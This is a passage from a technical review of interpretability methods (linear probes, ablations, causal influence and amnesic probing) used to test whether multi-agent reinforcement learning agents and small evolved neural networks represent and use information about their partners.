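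Cao ran the trained agents and fitted linear probes to predict the partner's corridor at particular time steps. Cao scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three corridors. Each F1 score combines the share of the probe's predictions for that corridor that are right with the share of true cases it identifies. The probe scored 0.344 at step 0, about the same as random guessing, and 0.903 by step 5. We would expect this if the information came from watching the partner, since there is nothing to watch at step 0.

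The probe may score highly just by reading the partner's current position from the hidden state. After five moves on such a small grid, the partner has probably entered its corridor, where A can see it, so its position would give the right answer even if A had inferred nothing about where the partner was going. A probe on the raw observations would test this, but Cao reports none. The comparison would be most useful at the early steps, while the partner is still in the shared starting zone.

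The right baseline also depends on how the goals are assigned. If the agents never receive the same corridor, A's own goal rules out one of the three, so anyone who knew that goal could guess the partner's correctly half the time. The score of 0.344 suggests either that the assignments were independent or that A's own goal wasn't yet linearly readable in the layer Cao probed.

Cao considers the shared weights a major confound, because the decodable intent might be an artefact of the common network instead of an inference from observation. The chance-level score at step 0 fits the argument that the weights don't supply the goal, but they could still explain why it becomes so easy to decode. Training the agents with separate weights, as Cao plans to do, would address this. A simpler check would be to train a probe on A's own goal and test it on the partner's. If the probe transferred, A's network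 would be using much the same features for both goals.

### Why the injection failed

To test whether A used the information, Cao took the probe's weights for one corridor, scaled them to the size of the hidden state, and added them to A's state during an episode. A's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its longer-term behaviour did not change. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, shifting the probabilities 1.35 times as much.

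Cao's explanation is that logistic regression finds the direction that best predicts the label, but the policy may respond to a different one. Suppose two units both carry the partner's goal, one cleanly and one with a lot of noise, and the policy uses only the noisy one. The probe will put most of its weight on the clean unit, and pushing the state in that direction will barely affect the action. Such a mismatch could easily occur in A's network. Its final projection turns 2,016 numbers into 256, so at least 1,760 independent directions in its input have no effect on its output. Cao also suggests that the network spreads the partner's intent over many weakly correlated dimensions, and that a choice of corridor is further removed from any particular computation than a single move is. Similar injections did work in a recurrent agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban alone, where the probes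 targeted single moves.

At least two other explanations are possible. A may not need the partner's goal, because it can avoid most collisions by checking whether the next cell is free. Or A may use the goal but correct the false information as soon as it sees the partner again.

Transplanting a real state would help decide between them. A researcher could record A's hidden state in two episodes that differ only in the partner's goal, then copy the state from one into the other at every step. If A's route changed, the state would contain something A uses that the probe's direction missed. If it didn't change, the geometric explanation would be much less plausible. To test whether the code is spread out, the researcher could remove the probe's direction from the recorded states and train a second probe on what remains. If the second probe scored about as well as the first, that would mean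 the information is also available in other directions.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) successfully carried out a transplant of this kind. They trained a transformer to predict the joint behaviour of two simple simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. Linear probes recovered what an ideal observer would believe about each agent's internal state, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992, and the two sets of beliefs occupied separate subspaces. Replacing one belief with the belief from a different sequence closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the unedited prediction and the ideal one. This kind of steering worked less well for some other processes.

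This transformer's only task is prediction, so it has to use these beliefs, whereas Cao's agent only has to reach a goal without colliding. The transformer also takes no part in the interaction, yet it developed a separate representation of each agent. Such a clear separation therefore does not require communication.

### Where the other agents will end up

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash et al., 2018) studies three agents that have to cover three landmarks on a plane, one each, without colliding. Each agent receives 14 numbers: its velocity and position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. It receives no messages and has no memory.

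Ordinary training made the agents too predictable to probe. One agent took the same landmark in 99 per cent of the episodes in which the group covered all three landmarks, so a probe could predict its destination without using the hidden state. The researchers therefore probed agents trained with their order shuffled in every episode. They recorded 4,000 episodes, held out a quarter for testing, and fitted a separate linear probe at each of the 25 time steps. Probes on an agent's first hidden layer predicted the other agents' final landmarks 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for chance. Probes on the second layer and on the raw observations did worse, and probes on the agent's actions did no better than chance.

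The comparison with raw observations is an advantage over Cao's study, but the result has other explanations. When the agents succeed, each takes a different landmark, so knowing an agent's own target rules out one option for the others. The fairer baseline may therefore be close to 50 per cent, the bottom of the reported range. The agents also have no memory and can't see each other's velocities, so they can only infer another agent's destination from current positions. A linear probe can't easily compute which landmark is nearest to an agent from coordinates, but a layer of nonlinear units makes this easier, perhaps even with random weights. An untrained network would have been a useful control, but the paper doesn't report one.

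A behavioural test also suggests that the agents with ordinary training did little to infer their partners' intentions. Matiisen and colleagues paired one agent at a time with two scripted partners that always went to fixed landmarks. The agent that went to the same landmark 99 per cent of the time completed the task in 78 per cent of trials when the partners left that landmark free, but in only 5 and 2 per cent when they left one of the other two free. It seems to have learned a fixed division of labour instead of watching its partners. Agents trained with shuffling succeeded about equally often with scripted and trained partners.

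### How good the partner is

In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024), agents can convey information through ordinary actions that other agents observe. Agents that learn together without a dedicated communication channel might therefore still learn to signal through their movements.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, avoids both this problem and shared weights. The researchers trained the partners separately and froze them, so the partners could not learn to signal to the agent under study. That agent has a 128-unit recurrent layer. It earns a reward for delivering soup and, early in training, for putting onions in the pot and cooking the soup, but never for modelling its partner. It can order its partner to switch between preparing ingredients and serving.

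The probes predict the partner's speed at each job, which is an ability rather than an intention. For each partner, the researchers used 16 episodes to train the probes and four to test them. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random vectors, but their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience with its partner. Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs, lower for agents that had trained with a single partner, and lowest for agents that had trained with varied partners but could not assign the jobs.

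The researchers conclude that agents model their partners when they can act on the information. That is plausible, but the ability to assign jobs also changes what the hidden state contains. Agents that can assign jobs tend to give each partner the job it does faster, so a probe might detect the agent's own decision rather than a model of the partner. Agents that couldn't assign jobs watched the partner do one job until a switch halfway through, so for much of the episode they had less evidence about the other job.

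Agents may not need to watch a partner to judge it. In another experiment, agents could perceive only their own square and what they were holding. Those trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for those trained with a single partner. The paper gives no probe accuracies for these agents, but their performance suggests that they could judge a partner by its effect on their own work.

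### Task state in team games

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) probed agents that play Capture the Flag in teams and cannot communicate outside the game. They trained linear probes on 4.5 million game situations to answer 200 yes-or-no questions about the past, present and future, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate.

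One unit was active if and only if the teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread across many units after 45,000 training games, but a single unit carried it by about 200,000 games. So a localized code for a partner's situation can develop without any message channel, and finding such a unit in communicating agents would not show that it exists for communication. The unit here may simply reflect what the agent sees, because the game displays the status of the flags on the screen.

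*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) includes the raw-observation baseline that many of these studies lack. Its players also have no communication channel and must infer each other's intent from movement. The researchers compared a linear probe on the player's recurrent state with one on five consecutive observations. The recurrent-state probe was better at decoding whether the teammate was closest to the ball, but the observation probe was better at decoding whether the teammate had fallen. The network had therefore made the first fact easier to decode and the second harder, possibly because the second mattered less to its play.

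Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked further ahead. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The researchers trained small nonlinear networks to predict future events from its recurrent state, such as which building a team would attack. The label for an event is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\ x_t)$$

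where $x_t$ is 1 when the event happens and $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$. With about 7.5 steps per second, an event one minute away has a label of roughly 0.6. Predictions about the agent's own team stopped improving after about 10,000 versions of the model, while those about the enemy kept improving up to the last, version 56,000.

Raiman and colleagues see evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. But they report no baseline on raw observations, and a nonlinear decoder might predict an attack from the players' positions even if the hidden state contained no plan. In one match, the decoder predicted an attack on a tower, then dropped the prediction when an enemy came to defend it. The agent may have changed its plan, or the decoder may have just responded to the enemy's new position. The enemy results also have the shared-weights problem, because the system played against itself in the test games.

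*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that training OpenAI Five's decoder for the probability of winning also made small changes to the agent. This decoder was therefore not strictly a probe, because its training may have helped create the information it decoded. The developers prevented the other decoders from changing the agent.

### The same task with and without a channel

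Agents with no communication channel can carry information in their hidden states about where a partner is going, how well it works and what it is holding, so finding the same information in agents that communicate isn't evidence that they have a communication component.

A matched comparison would train agents with and without a communication channel on the same task and with the same architecture. Each condition would have its own weights and several random starts, and the same kind of probe would be fitted to the hidden states at every time step.

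| Training | Messages during the test | What the hidden state can reflect about the partner's goal |
|---|---|---|
| With a channel | Intact | The partner's movements and messages |
| With a channel | Swapped with those from other episodes | The partner's movements, and messages about the wrong goal |
| Without a channel | None | The partner's movements |

The clearest evidence would come before any agent moves. In Cao's grid, a probe decodes the partner's goal only at chance at step 0. If agents with a channel exchanged one message at that point and the probe's score jumped, movement could not explain the increase. The swapped messages would show whether the hidden state matches the message or the partner's actual goal when the two conflict.

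No study appears to have run this comparison. The kitchen experiment comes closest, because assigning jobs works like a one-way channel. But the experimenters fixed the meaning of the orders in advance, and the agent learns nothing about its partner from them.

Agents might also not use the channel to communicate the variable in question. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016) describes simulated cars that broadcast vectors to each other to avoid collisions. Their hidden states varied widely, but many of the vectors they sent were close to zero. A researcher would therefore need a classifier on the messages, as well as one on the hidden states, to check that the messages contain the partner's goal.

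A channel also complicates comparisons between probes because it changes how the partner behaves. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of language models play repeated two-choice games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. Messages cut the rate at which the models switched actions from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. The study doesn't measure whether one model's hidden state contains the other's intent, but it shows how comparing probes with and without a channel could mislead. Without messages, one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, switched on every round in 91.5 per cent of its runs, so its partner could predict its next action almost perfectly from the last one. A probe for the partner's intent might then score as well without a channel as with one, even if the messages were informative. To avoid this, a researcher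 could replay the same recorded partner actions to agents with and without a channel, or compare each probe with a classifier that receives only the partner's past actions.

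## Small evolved networks examined neuron by neuron

A speaker that looks at photographs has too many units for a researcher to follow each one. In a network of only three to six neurons, a researcher can in principle work out the whole mechanism, including which neuron holds the referent, for how long, and what else that neuron does. Several groups have evolved pairs of agents with networks this small that communicate about distant places. Beer (2003) established this kind of analysis in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, using a single agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. Beer analysed the agent's network, body and surroundings as one dynamical system, a set of quantities whose rates of change depend on their current values.

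### How a small network remembers

Most of these agents have a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN). Each neuron $i$ has a state $y_i$ that changes according to

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau_i}\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,o_j + \sum_k g_{ki} I_k - y_i\Big)$$

Here $o_j = \sigma(y_j + \theta_j)$ is the output of neuron $j$, and the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ keeps it between 0 and 1. The bias $\theta_j$ sets how easily that neuron becomes active, and $w_{ji}$ is the strength of its connection to neuron $i$. $I_k$ is the reading of sensor $k$, weighted by $g_{ki}$. The term $-y_i$ makes the state decay, and the time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly.

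The time constant limits how long a neuron can retain information on its own. *Nectar of the Bots* (Fox and Bullock, 2022) uses a slight variant of this equation with time constants between 50 and 100, and its trials last 300 units of time. Without feedback, the effect of a sensor reading at the start of a trial would shrink to 5 per cent or less of its original size by the end.

Feedback can preserve information for longer. The slope of $\sigma$ is at most 1/4, so a neuron that excites itself with a weight above 4 can have two stable levels for the same input. The level it settles at can record a past event. An agent can also use its body as memory, because its motor neurons set its speed and its position stays where the last movement left it.

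A genetic algorithm finds the weights. It scores a population of candidate parameter lists on the task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. The procedure does not reward a network for having separate parts.

### Reference without a channel

Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, argued that a model with an isolated channel cannot explain how signals develop out of other behaviour. Quinn's simulated robots have only proximity sensors and wheels. Two of them have to travel 25 centimetres together without colliding or losing each other. In the strategy that evolved, the robot that first faces its partner moves back and forth until the partner turns round, and then drives forward while the partner backs away. These movements originally helped the robots approach each other safely and only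 later coordinated the pair. The robots have no referent to communicate about, since the task involves nothing beyond their immediate surroundings.

*Evolving referential communication in embodied dynamical agents* (Williams, Beer and Gasser, 2008) studies a speaker and a listener that move on a ring and sense each other only at short range. Each has its own five-neuron network, and one genome encodes both. Only the speaker senses how far it is from a target, and the listener has to end up at that target. When both could move freely, some speakers pushed and pulled the listener to the target, while others stopped near the target and waited. In these pairs, the speaker's position holds the information, and the listener doesn't need to remember the target.

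The researchers then restricted the speaker to a quarter of the ring and placed four targets outside that quarter. The listener had to finish the journey alone, so once the agents parted, only its neural state and position could carry information about the target's location. The pairs evolved a distinct movement for each target but communicated poorly about places in between. With ten targets, they evolved a code that worked across the whole range.

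These speakers have their own network, but it can't be called a component dedicated to signalling, because a speaker has no other task to compare with signalling. Campos and Froese (2017) instead gave both the speaker and the listener copies of the same three-neuron network in *Referential communication as a collective property of a brain-body-environment-body-brain system*. The two agents move along a line. The speaker has to stay between 0 and 0.3, and the target lies between 0.5 and 1. Each neuron receives input from one sensor. The first sensor gives the agent's own position, and the second switches on when the agents are within 0.4 of each other. The third gives the speaker its distance from the target and gives the listener a constant −1. The agents have no signalling channel, so the speaker can influence the listener only by moving into or out of range.

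### Contact time as a message

Campos and Froese's best network brought the listener within 0.05 of the target in 97 per cent of trials. When Fox and Bullock repeated the experiment, the two networks they analysed did so in 99.2 per cent and 98 per cent of trials. A listener that ignored the speaker and always went to the middle of the target range would succeed in about 20 per cent.

In the more accurate network, both agents first move right for about 100 time units. The speaker stops at its boundary while the listener continues out of range, which cancels the effect of their random starting positions. Both then turn back. The speaker turns again at a time that depends on the target's location, which shifts when the two regain contact. The time at which they regain contact has a correlation of −0.996 with the target's location. The listener's second turn depends on this contact, and the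 listener reaches the target as the trial ends. In the other network, the agents separate to the left, and the total time they spend in contact indicates the target's location, with a correlation of −0.989.

Fox and Bullock also plotted the activity of all three neurons for six target locations. The listener's activity follows the same path for all six until the speaker's behaviour begins to affect it, and then the paths branch according to the target. The paths bend sharply when the speaker reaches a boundary or the agents lose contact. Removing the speaker at any time before the last loss of contact tends to harm the listener's performance, so the signal is spread over a period of interaction rather than delivered at these bends.

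After the last contact, the listener's sensors provide no new information about the target. If all target locations are equally likely, a success rate of 99.2 per cent implies that the listener still carries at least 2.2 bits about the location, by the same reasoning as in Fano's inequality. Its three neurons and its position must together hold this information. The listener's position and speed together identify the target, though neither does alone. For example, if 100 time units remain, a listener at 0.1 with a speed of 0.006 and a listener at 0.3 with a speed of 0.004 will both arrive at 0.7.

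Fox and Bullock conclude that the listener doesn't need to store a representation of the target. It only has to set off at the right speed to arrive as the trial ends. A probe given the neural state and the listener's position could still recover the target's location, even though no part of the network stores that location separately for later use.

*From embodied interaction to compositional referential communication* (Campos and Froese, 2019) extends the task to two dimensions. Each agent has six neurons, and both roles again use the same network. The duration of the interaction correlates with the target's distance and the angle with its direction, much as in the honey bee's waggle dance. During the interaction, the relation between the two bodies specifies the referent. Once they separate, the listener has to rely on its own neural state and position. Campos and Froese describe the behaviour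 as "interactive mindshaping" and reject the idea that the speaker transfers informational content.

Agents that do not signal by moving can also evolve a code based on timing. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) gave simulated robots a dedicated channel for signals about distant food. The robots evolved to vary the delay and duration of their signals rather than the strength, which they could also have varied. In *A Signal-Centric Perspective on the Evolution of Symbolic Communication* (2021), by contrast, CTRNN agents with a dedicated channel mostly evolved signals resembling pulse amplitude modulation, an engineering technique that encodes information in the strength of pulses.

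### Two speakers at once

Fox and Bullock then gave both agents information to communicate. The agents start together at the origin with identical networks in identical states. One senses a target on the left and the other a target on the right, and both have to reach whichever target is farther from the origin. Neither agent can tell which target that is from its own sensors alone. Each agent also senses its exact distance from its partner, whereas the earlier agents sensed only contact.

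Agents that could do this task were much harder to evolve. Over 20 runs, the median best fitness was close to 0.6, where 1 would mean that both agents always finish exactly on the correct target. A few runs reached about 0.9. Performance fell steeply for many target locations outside the range used during evolution.

In a few trials of one successful network, the agents seemed to settle on a target at about time 120, when one agent either turned towards its own target or continued to follow its partner. Fox and Bullock then ran the network on a fine grid of target locations and found that the movements of both agents already depended on which target was correct by about time 50, more than a fifth of the trial earlier than their visible behaviour had suggested. Slight early differences in movement, which the noiseless sensors register exactly, are enough to make one agent the leader and the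 other the follower.

Each agent uses the same three neurons to speak and listen at the same time. The information about which target is correct is in the joint state of the pair, which consists of six neurons and two positions. Removing either agent during the trial harms the other's performance. Fox and Bullock acknowledge that their account in terms of turning points may not capture the true causal mechanism, even though all the parts are known.

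### Labels that the listener has to keep

A listener that has to reach a known location can set off immediately. Fox and Bullock suggest that memory would matter more if the listener had to recognise the referent later. Yao, Nunley and Izquierdo tested roughly this situation in *Go by Its Name* (2023). Their speaker communicates one of two or three labels, and neither agent knows where the labelled target is, so the listener has to explore and identify the target when it finds it. The agents typically distinguish labels by the number and length of their contacts. Several kinds of listener evolved interneurons, neurons between the sensors and the motors, that store information from both the communication and the environment. The listener's memory for the label is therefore partly in neurons that also respond to what it encounters while searching.

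Gaul and Izquierdo, in *Cognitive Distinctions as a Language for Cognitive Science*, traced a similar memory to a single neuron. Their agents move around a ring and sense only how close the nearest object is. The speaker passes a target, which is either one post or a pair of posts, and then meets the listener. The listener must then stop at the matching target and not at the other one. Both agents use the same five-neuron network, except that the connections to the two motors are swapped. The researchers ran 176 populations, obtained 16 successful solutions and analysed one of them.

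Two of the network's three interneurons could be removed without noticeably affecting performance, and the third could be replaced with a constant output of 1. That left two motor neurons to carry out the whole task. Both excite themselves with weights of more than 9, well above the 4 needed for two stable levels. With no object in range, the pair has one stable state for fast movement and another for slow movement in the opposite direction.

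The speaker stores the referent in its speed. It continues at full speed after passing one post and slows down after passing two. Its speed is also the signal, because it determines how often the agents meet. The listener meets a fast speaker three times, and these contacts raise the output of one of the listener's motor neurons in steps towards a threshold. A slow speaker leaves that neuron at a lower step. The step determines how the listener responds to the posts. Some of the steps are not resting points, but the network's state drifts so slowly in that region that the difference lasts long enough for the task.

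The listener's code for the referent is therefore localized in one neuron, but that neuron isn't dedicated to communication because it also drives a motor. The listener also relies partly on repeated physical contact with the posts to reach the correct target. From the highest step, the first contact has the same effect in Gaul and Izquierdo's classification whether there is one post or two. If there are two, the listener reverses and runs into them again, and the extra contacts eventually send it on to the correct target. A probe that used only the class of state after the first contact could not distinguish one post from two, even though the agent eventually responds correctly to both.

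Gaul and Izquierdo chose this agent because they could reduce it to two neurons, so it may not be typical of the 16. They warn against calling such a process "recognition" or "storage" just because the agent completes the task. Manicka had studied the information dynamics of similar agents in *Analysis of Evolved Agents Performing Referential Communication* (2012). Fox and Bullock cite that work on how hard it is to interpret such networks as symbol processors.

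### Calls that sustain the caller's own escape

When movement is the only signal, a researcher can't disrupt signalling without also disrupting movement. The evolved agents in Nunley's *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* have a separate output for calls. Two agents with copies of the same five-neuron network move over a patchwork of two types of cover. A predator strikes every 150 time steps, and only agents in the safe type of cover survive. One agent, the sentinel, receives a warning of which type is safe, while its partner relies on calls. A call is either on or off. Each agent has one sound input, which adds its partner's call to its own call from the previous step.

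More than 2,000 evolutionary runs produced 112 agents with perfect survival in 20 test trials. Nunley examined each agent alone with fixed inputs, recording when it called and whether its calls or movements changed when it could not hear itself. Three strategies accounted for 91 of the agents. Nunley then removed one or both sources of sound in the full two-agent task, where every agent had a fitness of 1.0 with its hearing intact.

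| Strategy | Agents | Fitness without own calls | Fitness without partner's calls | Fitness without any calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers, which call after reaching safe cover | 44 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm indicators, which call during a threat and do not depend on hearing themselves | 25 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers, which call during a threat and depend on hearing themselves | 22 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

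Nunley attributes the differences to the order of events. A safety caller has already escaped when it starts calling, so it loses little if it can't hear itself. A self-regulatory caller starts calling when the warning arrives, and hearing itself helps keep its network in the state that drives its escape. Consistent with this, 47 per cent of all agents that call during a threat depend on hearing themselves, compared with 10 per cent of those that call from safety.

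A self-regulatory caller retains information about the threat partly through a loop outside its network: its call leaves through the output and returns through the input one step later. A researcher might use a probe to decode the threat from the agent's five neurons and trace that state to the call, but would be wrong to conclude that the state serves only to inform the partner, because disrupting the call can also disrupt the caller's escape.

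The ablation is strong evidence that the pair's survival depends on the caller hearing its own call, but the figure of 0.40 is not fully independent of the earlier tests. Nunley defined self-regulatory callers by how much they changed when they could not hear themselves, so a large loss in the full task mainly confirms that those tests predict behaviour there. An agent could also qualify because its calls changed, even if its movements did not. Some of the lost fitness could therefore come from a partner that received the wrong calls. Reporting survival separately for the sentinel and its partner would show how much of the loss comes from the sentinel's own failure to escape.

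The strategy names may also be misleading about what the calls refer to. To survive every attack, the partner needs to know which of the two cover types is safe, and a call that meant only "predator" or "I am safe" would not indicate this. Nunley's profiles average over the two cover types, so an agent that called only when the first type was safe would appear to call half the time, whether or not it was in safe cover. It could therefore look like an alarm indicator. At least some of the calls probably identify a cover type, and a message classifier trained to predict the safe type from the sequence of calls could test this.

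Tests with fixed inputs can also miss communication altogether. Twelve agents called equally in safe, unsafe and predator-free conditions, and eight of them also showed no response to sudden changes in safety. But all twelve survived less often in the full task when Nunley removed their calls.

The robots in *Self-Organization of Communication in Evolving Robots* (Marocco and Nolfi, 2006) received their own signals from the previous time step, although Nunley presents self-hearing as missing from earlier minimal models. Nunley goes further by showing how often agents come to depend on self-hearing, across more than a hundred independently evolved solutions.

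### Whether three to six neurons leave room for a separate part

In Campos and Froese's three-neuron agents, every neuron receives a sensor reading and one also drives the motor. No neuron is reserved for communication, yet the agents refer accurately to places that only one agent can sense, so reference doesn't require a dedicated component.

However, the design guarantees part of this result. If an agent's movement is its signal, damaging the signal also damages the movement, so the agent could not have a signaling component that can be damaged without affecting movement. Nunley's agents could have one because they signal with sound. Of their 83 evolved parameters, 11 belong only to the sound input and the call output, by design. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the five neurons between the input and output serves only the calls, because Nunley cut the sound input and didn't silence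 neurons.

The main objection is that networks this small have too few neurons to specialize. Three neurons with several jobs have to share them, whereas a network with thousands of units could reserve some for messages with little loss of capacity for other jobs. Nunley raises the related concern that small networks may use their own calls as external memory because they have so little internal memory, and that larger ones might not need to.

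The five-neuron agents provide limited evidence against this objection. Gaul and Izquierdo's agent had three spare neurons and could do the task without any of them varying. The interneurons in Yao and colleagues' listeners stored both the label and information about the surroundings. Spare neurons therefore don't automatically become dedicated to communication. But these agents had only two or three spare neurons, and both tasks closely tie the use of the message to movement, which favours sharing.

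Larger networks can organise information differently. In Jaderberg and colleagues' Capture the Flag agents, a distributed code became localized during training, so the layout can depend on how long a network trains as well as on its task. The evolved agents show that communication is possible without a separate part of the network for it, but not that this is usual in large networks. A direct test would be to evolve agents with 5, 20 and 100 neurons on Nunley's task, silence each neuron in turn, and measure calling and escape separately. If neurons that affect only the calls became more common as the networks grew, the sharing of neurons between calling and escape in the smallest agents would be largely a consequence of their size.

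## Interventions that test what a decoded state is used for

Researchers test what a network uses a decoded state for by changing something and checking which behaviour changes with it. One way is to silence neurons one at a time. The easiest is to alter a message in the channel, which can be done without changing either network.

### Informative messages that nobody uses

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, which is what a message classifier tests. An agent shows positive listening if some message would change its behaviour. Formally, an agent with policy $\pi$ and observation $o$ listens positively if there is a message $m$ for which

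$$\lVert \pi(o, m) - \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) \rVert_\tau > 0$$

where $\mathbf{0}$ is a blank message and the left side measures the distance between the courses of action that the agent would be expected to follow.

Lowe and colleagues' agents can have the first without the second. Two agents each choose one of two, four or eight actions, and a table sets each agent's payoff for every combination of choices. Both agents see all the payoffs, which are drawn at random each round. Before acting, they take turns sending one symbol. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own next action. It was close to zero for random symbols and clearly positive for trained agents, as if the agents were announcing their plans.

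The researchers then trained new agents under altered conditions.

| Training condition | Consistency, 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| A random symbol replaces every message before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message layer keeps its random starting weights | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

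In the second condition, no messages arrived, yet consistency stayed the same and the agents received about as much reward. The consistency comes from the architecture. The action layer is linear, so the last hidden layer has to separate situations by the action they require. A message layer that takes the same hidden layer as input reflects this separation even without training. When separate networks produced the messages and actions, the correlation between them nearly vanished.

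An agent's messages can therefore reveal its plan just because two output layers take the same vector as input. Lowe and colleagues note that sharing layers in this way is common. They also found that the listeners had no use for the messages because the opponent's action was already mostly predictable from the payoffs. A probe predicted that action about as well without the opponent's message as with it.

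### Changing the message and nothing else

Correlations between messages and the listener's actions are also unreliable evidence that the listener uses the messages. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) scores positive listening by how well a classifier predicts an agent's actions from the messages it receives. If both agents have seen the same predator, the speaker's message may predict the listener's escape even when the listener ignores it. A listener can also use messages without any correlation appearing. If one agent always announces its action truthfully, the other always makes the best reply, and payoffs are random, then each of the two possible replies to a given announcement is best in half the games. Announcements and replies are therefore uncorrelated across games, although the second agent uses every announcement.

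Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both errors by working out what the listener would have done after a different message. For a message $m$, the causal influence on one listener is

$$c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a \mid m, s, u)\ \Big\|\ \sum_{\tilde m} p(\tilde m \mid s)\, p(a \mid \tilde m, s, u)\Big]$$

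Here $a$ is the listener's next action, $s$ is what it observes and $u$ is its recurrent state. To compute the score, a researcher stops the game at one moment, runs the listener's policy on every message the speaker might have sent, and averages the resulting action probabilities, weighted by how likely each message was. The score is the divergence between the listener's actual probabilities and this average. For example, if two messages are equally likely and the listener goes left 90 per cent of the time after one and 10 per cent after the other, the average probability of going left is 50 per cent, and either message has an influence of 0.53 bits. The researcher holds $u$ fixed because it carries information from earlier observations and messages, which could otherwise affect both the current message and the action.

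Lowe and colleagues applied a similar measure to their agents. In the two-action game the average influence was only 0.022 nats (about 0.03 bits) above the lowest possible value, and with eight actions it was indistinguishable from it. (Their published minimum is the logarithm of the number of symbols, where the formula would give zero, so only the excess is informative.)

Real influence can also be rare. Jaques and colleagues rewarded speakers for influencing others in two games about sharing a limited supply of apples. Even these speakers exceeded their own average influence in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. The agents most influenced by messages tended to earn higher rewards, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. This suggests that the messages were useful, though agents that play better for other reasons might also respond more to messages.

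Wolff and colleagues found the same sparseness in their version of Pong by replacing messages with noise at selected steps. With one-symbol messages, games lasted an average of 844 steps without noise, 803 with noise only on steps where changing the message barely affected the action, and 444 with noise on the other steps. A test at a few random steps could easily miss such communication.

The result also depends on what replaces the message. Lowe and colleagues warn against blanking the channel after training, because networks can fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful. Noise has a related drawback, since a random symbol may be a valid message with the wrong content. In Wolff and colleagues' second game, noise made the agents do worse than agents that had never had a channel. A safer replacement is a real message that the same speaker sent in another episode.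 *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) uses this kind of replacement for messages between language models.

Researchers disagree about how much influence counts as listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls the original definition a relatively weak demand and adds a stricter one. Peters and colleagues use a looser definition, which includes an agent that actively processes a message and then disregards it. By their definition, a probe on the listener's hidden state could be evidence of listening even if no message ever changed an action. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports that high causal influence is both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. But the one-step version of the measure covers only the listener's next action, so it would give zero to a listener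 that stores a message and acts on it ten steps later.

### Four ways to intervene inside an agent

To test units by ablation, a researcher scores each of the trained agent's behaviours on a set of episodes, then holds the units' outputs constant, usually at zero or their averages, and runs the same episodes again. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen units shows how much harm comes from ablating that many units at all. If ablating the original units makes signalling worse by more than that, signalling depended on them.

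Information often lies along a direction that combines many units, and a researcher can remove the direction instead. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for a property and use its weights $w$ to edit each hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The probe's score $w \cdot h'$ is now zero for every input. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers train a new probe on the edited states, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the network on the final edited states. One control removes the same number of random directions. A second control adds the correct label back and retrains the later layers. If performance does not recover, the edit must have destroyed something besides the property.

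They tried this on the final layer of BERT, which predicted words with about 94 per cent accuracy before any edit.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a phrase starts at this word | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
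| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

A probe can easily recover where phrases start from BERT's vectors, but removing that information does not hurt word prediction. This removal test breaks down for grammatical role, because it removes 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and losing that many ruins word prediction whichever ones they are. Even when the correct role was given back, word-prediction accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent.

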